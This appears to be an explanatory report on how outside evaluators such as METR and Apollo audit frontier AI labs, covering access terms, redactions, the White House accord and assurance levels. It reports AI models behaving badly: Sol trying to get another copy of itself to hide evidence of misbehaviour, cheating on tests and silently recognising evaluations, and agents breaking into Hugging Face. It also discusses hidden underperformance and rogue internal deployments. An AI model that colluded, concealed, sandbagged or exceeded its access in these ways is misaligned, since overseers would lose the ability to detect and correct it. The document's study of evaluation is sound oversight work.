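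### How far more access narrows the gap

METR has tried to deal with hidden abilities by gathering more kinds of evidence. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning text. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review turned up many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading.

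METR again had access to the reasoning text when it tested Sol, and OpenAI also told it about incidents from the company's internal use of the model. Some were serious, including attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found the incidents somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and OpenAI had disclosed it, which suggested that the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. OpenAI had also avoided training the model on the content of its reasoning text, since doing so could have taught it to hide bad intentions.

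Evidence like this can break the equality that Seth and Sankarapu's argument depends on. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding something serious, and that a model with nothing to hide always gets a clean record. If a model that is hiding something passes nine times in ten, a clean record lowers the 10% only to about 9%. If reading the model's reasoning and incident history reduces its chance of passing to two in ten, a clean record lowers the 10% to about 2%. More access therefore helps only as much as it makes hiding harder, but nobody knows how often a frontier model that is hiding something would pass. Researchers can estimate this only by planting hidden objectives in test models and seeing whether auditors find them, and those models may be easier to catch than one that developed a hidden objective by accident.

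Reasoning text may also become less revealing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, another outside group with early access, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI's system card acknowledges that Sol may recognise tests less often or may recognise them without saying so. METR observed substantial awareness of being tested in Sol's reasoning, which gives some support to the second, more worrying explanation. Anthropic has said that Claude Opus 4.6 can often tell a test from real use without saying so, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

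Anthropic had a model grade a sample of 1,000 transcripts from its tests of Opus 4.6's dangerous abilities, looking for deliberate underperformance. It assumed only that if Opus underperformed on purpose every time, its reasoning would probably mention this at least once. thezvi objects that this assumption may stop being true just when a model becomes capable enough for it to matter.

OpenAI partly addresses test recognition with a method that does not rely on the model's reasoning. It takes real conversations between users and an earlier model and has the new model respond instead, so the test closely resembles ordinary use. In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. This method measures how a model tends to behave, but it provides little evidence about the most the model could do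 for a determined user.

A clean record will become harder to interpret as models improve. METR says it could worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because training might have taught the model to evade monitoring. Telling real improvement from better concealment would require deep access to a company's internal systems, and METR considers it impossible in a traditional pre-release test. METR largely agrees with Seth and Sankarapu on this point. An auditor could look for the missing evidence both inside the model, as they would, and in the developer's incident records and training history, where METR would mainly look.

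METR's approach also has a weakness, because much of the extra evidence comes from the developer. OpenAI answered the questionnaires and decided which incidents to share. An evaluator that cannot check those answers is relying on more claims from the company it is evaluating, which is a reason for evaluators to work on company premises.

### Claude Opus 5.5, three months later

In September 2026 METR assessed whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model (METR, 2026). These questions address the danger more directly than a time horizon does, because the fear is that AI will speed up its own development faster than people can manage.

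METR could send requests to the model through an API for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contests like this help with the shortage of hard tasks because they are scored by the amount of improvement, so a more capable model can always score higher.

METR had already used the speedrun to measure what it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an AI model achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six models started from a highly optimised record and could each spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The estimate that people spend about $2,500 for each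 1% of speed comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and METR stresses that it is very uncertain. The expenditure horizon can measure higher levels of capability than a time horizon, but it covers a single project and is not obviously more precise.

METR's conclusions about Opus 5.5 were more limited than its conclusions about Sol. It did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

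Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It adds that external testing was consistent with this. But ten days of testing with five tasks could be consistent with a wide range of answers, so the statement is weaker than the outside endorsement readers could easily take it for.

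Six weeks later METR published a much deeper investigation inside Anthropic. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that AI capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This does not strictly contradict the system card. If AI accounted for 70% of the extra speed, for example, it would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.7, which is less than a doubling. The later study also covered newer internal models. Still, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which few readers of the September documents would have expected.

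Measurement had therefore improved mainly where METR had more access, and there the public could check less of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For tests of public models, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published later in November, described the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

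## Outside evaluators inside the company: METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2025, METR was commenting on drafts of Anthropic's risk reports. A year later, six METR staff had office space and company laptops at Anthropic. METR's access grew at nearly every step in between, but its freedom to publish increased at some steps and decreased at others, depending on the company and the agreement.

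Anthropic first wrote a report arguing that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage. METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for further evidence, in writing and in conversation. Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions as a result. An evaluator who sees both the redacted and unredacted versions can tell the public whether the missing passages would change the conclusion.

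### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and development in important fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. The company used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understood that field best.

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show the limits of its abilities, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

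Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research. METR also had material from an earlier review of Opus 4.6, for which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions. Seeing the survey questions let METR tell that the answers were not very informative. METR explains in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% would have picked the same answer as one who put it at 1%, but only the 1% estimate would support a conclusion that the risk was very low.

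Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR read summaries of these exchanges and saw no sign of strong pressure. It still objected that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, since such an answer may be harder to defend in a conversation than to select on a form. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that their responses were a main input to deciding whether Opus 4.6 belonged in a stricter safety category, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

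One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up, but Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no usable answer. The correction is small, but nobody could have made it from the published report.

METR also disputed the reasoning, arguing that the danger Anthropic described does not require full automation. If models ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously. METR considered it likely that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but thought Anthropic needed to argue this explicitly.

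METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. A bond would have paid out only if the claim had proved false, so Anthropic would have kept its money even though its evidence did not support the claim.

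METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished two versions on 27 April. The original version reviewed the report as it stood, and the second reviewed it with the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR dropped two objections from the second version because Anthropic planned to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. It kept the other objections because rewording the report could not fix the survey. METR recommends that readers use the original version.

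According to METR's *Updates*, the reviews came out on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the risk report nor the reviews applied to it. When a company claims that its model can't do something, a careful review of that claim can easily come out after the company has moved on to a model that might be able to do it.

Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from METR's review, though it did not do so, and a general right to veto publication. But it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. This probably protected METR more than the contract did.

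### Four companies at once

Most outside testing covers a single model that is about to be released. But a developer may use its most capable model internally, to write code and run experiments, months before the public hears of it. In February 2026, shortly before it began reviewing Anthropic's report, METR started a pilot that assessed companies instead of single models, which it intended to repeat periodically.

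METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which confidential facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report. The companies had no right to approve it, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

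METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human knowing about or permitting it. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that would withstand serious security measures. METR expected the second conclusion to become much weaker within months, and it tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

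Any participant could leave the pilot without METR disclosing its departure, until it approved the release of its confidential information. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and left. The companies could also redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and did not mention redactions of interesting supporting details.

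METR says it accepted these terms because it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this need affected its decisions throughout. It pushed back on relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but these choices all favour the companies, so the report's criticisms are more reliable than its lack of criticism on other points.

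This dependence is not financial. METR accepts free use of the companies' models but no payment or other funding from them. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and does not accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing any one company's goodwill would not threaten its finances.

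METR could not easily replace the access it gets from developers. It lists 15 reports evaluating particular models, 12 of which it produced in partnership with the developers. The other three are about Chinese models and involved no company. A reader commenting on the Frontier Risk Report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Refusing payment removes one reason for METR to please a company, but its need for access remains another.

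### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company gave METR data on training runs, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR's main estimate, described in the previous section, was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but considered that share very uncertain. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though its view of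 the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail.

Surveys of employees came up again, this time pointing towards more risk. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. A simple calculation shows how large that second effect can be. If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

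1 / (1 − f + f/12).

With f at 55%, this comes to about 2, so a twelvefold gain on a little over half the work would roughly double the overall pace. METR discounted both the reassuring survey in its spring review and the alarming polls in its autumn study, which is some evidence that it was judging them by their methods rather than their results.

For the study, METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An outsider would have had great difficulty discovering this, because the acceleration was clearest in models that Anthropic had not released. The correction became public on 5 November, more than two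 months after the report.

METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German republication of METR's summary, adds that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

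Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

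That is a serious reason for redaction, and it will apply to much of the best evidence about dangerous progress, because details that explain a speed-up also help others copy it. But redaction leaves the public to rely on METR's judgement instead of the evidence. METR considers this far from ideal, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit it together. A second evaluator with the same access could at least report whether it agreed with METR's reading, without revealing any of the evidence.

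### The resident team

Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement on 15 October 2026. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

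Anthropic gave up the right to block what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly describe these redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic is building a system with three tiers of evaluator:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started here with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
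- In the second tier they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.
- The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR was the only member in October.

The terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

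In practice, the redactions mattered more than the veto. Nobody has reported Anthropic using a veto against METR, but redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most useful in the eleven-week study. McCandlish stressed that the study was separate from the resident team, whose redaction terms are narrower. It is unclear whether those terms would have let METR publish the missing evidence, since figures on training efficiency, for example, might count as information about model architecture. The first serious disagreement over such a figure will make clear how narrow the redaction categories are.

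Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, arguing in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, he says, whereas six researchers at Anthropic would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents.

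Six people cannot review everything, as the objection says, but they can work from samples, as auditors in most fields do. Suppose each of the six read 50 randomly chosen incident records a day for 20 working days, 6,000 in all, and found no example of one kind of misbehaviour. By the rule used earlier for hospital summaries, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it occurs in fewer than one record in 2,000, provided they would recognise it. Six people can therefore detect a common problem, but they are much less likely to find a single decisive experiment or embarrassing memo unless somebody tells them where to look. Spending the month reading would also leave them no time to run their own tests.

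The reported terms also don't set a minimum period or stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Ending it would be visible, unlike a departure from the Frontier Risk Report pilot, and Anthropic would have to explain the decision to customers and investors. It would be easier to narrow METR's access gradually. Anthropic could move a sensitive project to systems that METR does not see, and METR might not know there was anything to object to.

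The resident team has had little time to produce results, and on 5 December 2026 METR's front page listed no report identified as the team's work. METR's 5 November reports on Anthropic came from the separate arrangement that began in August, so the new publication rights remain untested.

### OpenAI's shorter engagements

OpenAI said in 2025 that it had let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. It began letting them examine its internal systems more recently. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI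 devices that never left the building.

These precautions reflect AI companies' worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. METR had disclosed two security incidents that year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly reachable systems, although METR believes they got no sensitive information.

The pilot at OpenAI and a similar three-week exercise by a METR employee at Anthropic both found weaknesses in the companies' monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report on its system, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose that OpenAI had redacted it. Readers of the summary therefore knew less about what was missing than readers of the Frontier Risk Report did, even though METR had much deeper access to OpenAI's systems in the pilot. OpenAI had also kept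 the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, months after METR had published on four companies without their approval.

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire offer less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "deep access" to model versions, source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, but each assessor receives only what its agreed task requires.

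Apollo has the most clearly defined task. Six of its researchers will spend four months at OpenAI examining four claims about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to work covertly against its developers. The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first three are claims that something is absent, so they have the same weakness as claims of inability. Because OpenAI agreed on the claims, models and time periods in advance, Apollo may also be unable to follow a lead outside them.

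METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the broad survey METR proposed. METR and OpenAI have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which would cover monitoring. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and may not publicly share results for models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work and points out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

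The publication restrictions are more carefully defined than in the summer pilot. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and must list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may also ask to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. Apollo described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

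The arrangements compare as follows:

| | Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | OpenAI pilot, July to August 2026 | METR's team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Best internal models, reasoning text, confidential information | Internal code, documents, some staff | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | What the four agreed claims require |
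| Publication | No company approval | Broad summary only | No company approval | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions |
| Redaction | Any non-public information; METR noted only what it judged highly relevant | Sensitive information; evaluators could not disclose it | Narrow categories; METR may object publicly | Confidential information; Apollo may explain the effect |
| Payment | None to METR | None to METR | None to METR | Unclear |
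| Ending | Company could leave silently | Fixed at three weeks | Apparently Anthropic, at any time | Fixed at four months |

A fixed term protects an assessor from losing access partway through, or at least makes it obvious when access ends early. But the assessor must soon ask for renewal, and the companies decide whom to invite back. OpenAI could decline to invite Apollo back because of an unwelcome report, even if it had redacted nothing in that report.

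### Whether employees will talk

Much of the value of being inside a company comes from talking with its employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, is quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) as saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". A company's records are too large for a small team to read, and a single hint from an engineer can save weeks of searching.

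Von Arx objected that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's researchers may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the researchers must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

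Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. This rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But an employee who knows about a problem has to consider that the company may hear about the conversation, either beforehand or when Apollo asks for confirmation.

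Employees had recent reason to be cautious. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

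The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way he communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They later criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled hearing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why the talks were necessary after what Altman had promised.

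The public cannot tell which account of the dismissals is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds, because an employee who works with outside evaluators can still break legitimate confidentiality rules. Either way, other employees who are unsure what they may tell METR, and who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over such disclosures, can avoid the risk by saying nothing.

Anthropic's encouragement to employees to talk to METR as they would to a colleague reduces that uncertainty, and private interviews, which METR has asked developers to allow, would reduce it further. The law may not add much, because the whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 probably wouldn't cover a candid conversation with a nonprofit's researcher working inside the company.

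## A promise to hire auditors: the White House accord and four levels of audit

METR and Apollo Research negotiated their access one company at a time. On 29 September 2026, six companies jointly promised to bring in outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI of every kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as President Trump, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems.

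The companies agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
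- An internal team makes sure that the controls operate as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

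The outside auditor examines the developer's controls, so an auditor could give a favourable report without checking any evaluation claims. "As intended" presumably means as the developer intended, so a filter designed to stop half of all requests for help with a chemical weapon is operating as intended if it stops half. Monitoring a model's capabilities involves testing them, which brings the auditor closer to evaluation claims, but an auditor could confirm that the tests ran properly without judging whether they were hard enough.

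The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies say only that they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

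The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to apply. This could be useful if the auditors help improve the standards, but an auditor who helped design a control is poorly suited to judge it.

### What the companies left open

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, and would benefit from strict rules about who qualifies, but the gap is real. Brundage and colleagues had recommended an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects the accountants of US public companies, and the accord provides for neither.

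Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories promised to meet regularly and develop standards, but did not settle on a single testing method or a common auditor appointed by the government. They also did not set a frequency for audits, although an audit finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change.

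None of the four layers involves publishing anything. The outside auditor reports to the board committee, and customers, regulators and the public may never learn what the report contains or whether the company narrowed the audit's scope.

The accord also sets no penalty for a breach. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the accord as only "a start".

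Ordinary law could penalize a company that announced it had hired an independent auditor when it had not. The FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, pursues that kind of false statement. But the companies specified so little that almost any engagement would make the announcement true.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues published a scale for such audits in January 2026, eight months before the accord. Each AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how much confidence an audit supports. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organisations that could get more work if auditing expands, so they have a stake in promoting it. The paper nevertheless specifies what each level would miss.

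An audit can miss a lot by judging a company on only one of its parts. An auditor may examine a public model while the company runs a riskier one internally, or approve a system whose filters the company loosens a week later. A model may refuse harmful requests in a chat window but comply when other software divides the job into small steps. A company may also guard its public service well but leave its training computers poorly protected, so that a thief could steal the model and run it without any of the safeguards. Auditors can rule out more of these errors at higher audit levels.

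An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about a particular AI system. The auditor can send requests to several versions of the model, read its reasoning text and switch off safety filters, and also receives a little internal information. For everything else, including how the company trained the model, the auditor relies largely on the company's written statements. The auditor might report, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-1 audit can miss abilities that only appear with sophisticated elicitation, and it cannot detect deliberate concealment. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly at this level.

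At AAL-2, moderate assurance, the auditor also examines the company's practices. The company provides access to part of the models' inner workings, samples of its training and testing logs, records of how it allocates computing power, and its incident history. It also provides its unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe. The auditor interviews staff, repeats a sample of the company's own tests, and looks for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose. The auditor can then report that it reproduced the company's ability tests and that the company followed its own rules for releasing the model. The auditor still assumes that the areas it sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

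An AAL-2 audit could have settled much of the dispute over o3's score on FrontierMath. At this level, the auditor should detect cherry-picked results, and uses a statistical signature to confirm that the model it tested is the one the company released.

AAL-3, high assurance, requires that the auditor have full access to every model, the training data and internal communications about safety, and be able to examine any system or decision. The auditor tracks what the company's chips are doing, a practice called compute accounting, and can therefore state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Someone other than the company must fund the audit, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. Anyone relying on the audit must still trust that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

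Auditors at AAL-4, very high assurance, assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat them. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to people who report computing power the company has not accounted for. The hardware produces signed records of what it has run. An AAL-4 audit could support the conclusion that a company had kept to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous abilities, even if it had tried to evade detection. Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might need that much confidence. The auditors would still have to trust that nobody had found a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

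The paper's estimates of time and cost, which the authors call very uncertain, are these:

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
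| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because evaluators have already carried out such audits. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon, which mainly requires agreed methods and better ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on technology that was not ready. Compute accounting is hard to do well, and secure hardware that protects both the developer's model and the auditor's tests had been tried only on small, non-commercial systems. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since a $1 million audit would take 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, the threshold in California's SB 53.

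The scale mainly grades how well an audit withstands mistakes and deceit by the company, not how well anyone can measure the model. Auditors at AAL-4 could establish that a developer ran every test it reported, on the right model, and hid no bad results. The model could still have an ability that none of those tests revealed, although an auditor who can retrain a model has more ways to find one. Moving up the scale would make auditors much more likely to detect a lie about testing, but only slightly more likely to detect an honest mistake about what the model can do.

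### Which level the accord requires

Read strictly, the accord does not guarantee even AAL-1. Its wording would allow a consultant to read a company's policies, interview its safety team and report that the controls were operating as intended, without sending a single request to a model.

Yet the companies want to know whether their controls work in practice, and that takes an AAL-2 audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, an AAL-1 audit cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and what its staff do. A company could therefore keep its promise with an AAL-1 audit that cannot show whether its controls work, even though that is the question it promised to ask.

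Some companies will probably do more than the wording requires. METR's resident team at Anthropic has access close to AAL-2, and Apollo's planned four months at OpenAI are similar in length but limited to four claims. Since the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", Anthropic and OpenAI could perhaps meet the December deadline by naming evaluators they already have. Another signatory could hire the consultant with the questionnaire, and the White House could truthfully report that all of them had complied.

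### Europe's rule and its two exceptions

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more definite about when outsiders must test a model. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Code's safety chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. For each such risk, signatories commit to having both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. The independent evaluators need expertise in that risk, proper information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets.

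The Code lets a developer do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code appeared. The second is when the developer searched for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

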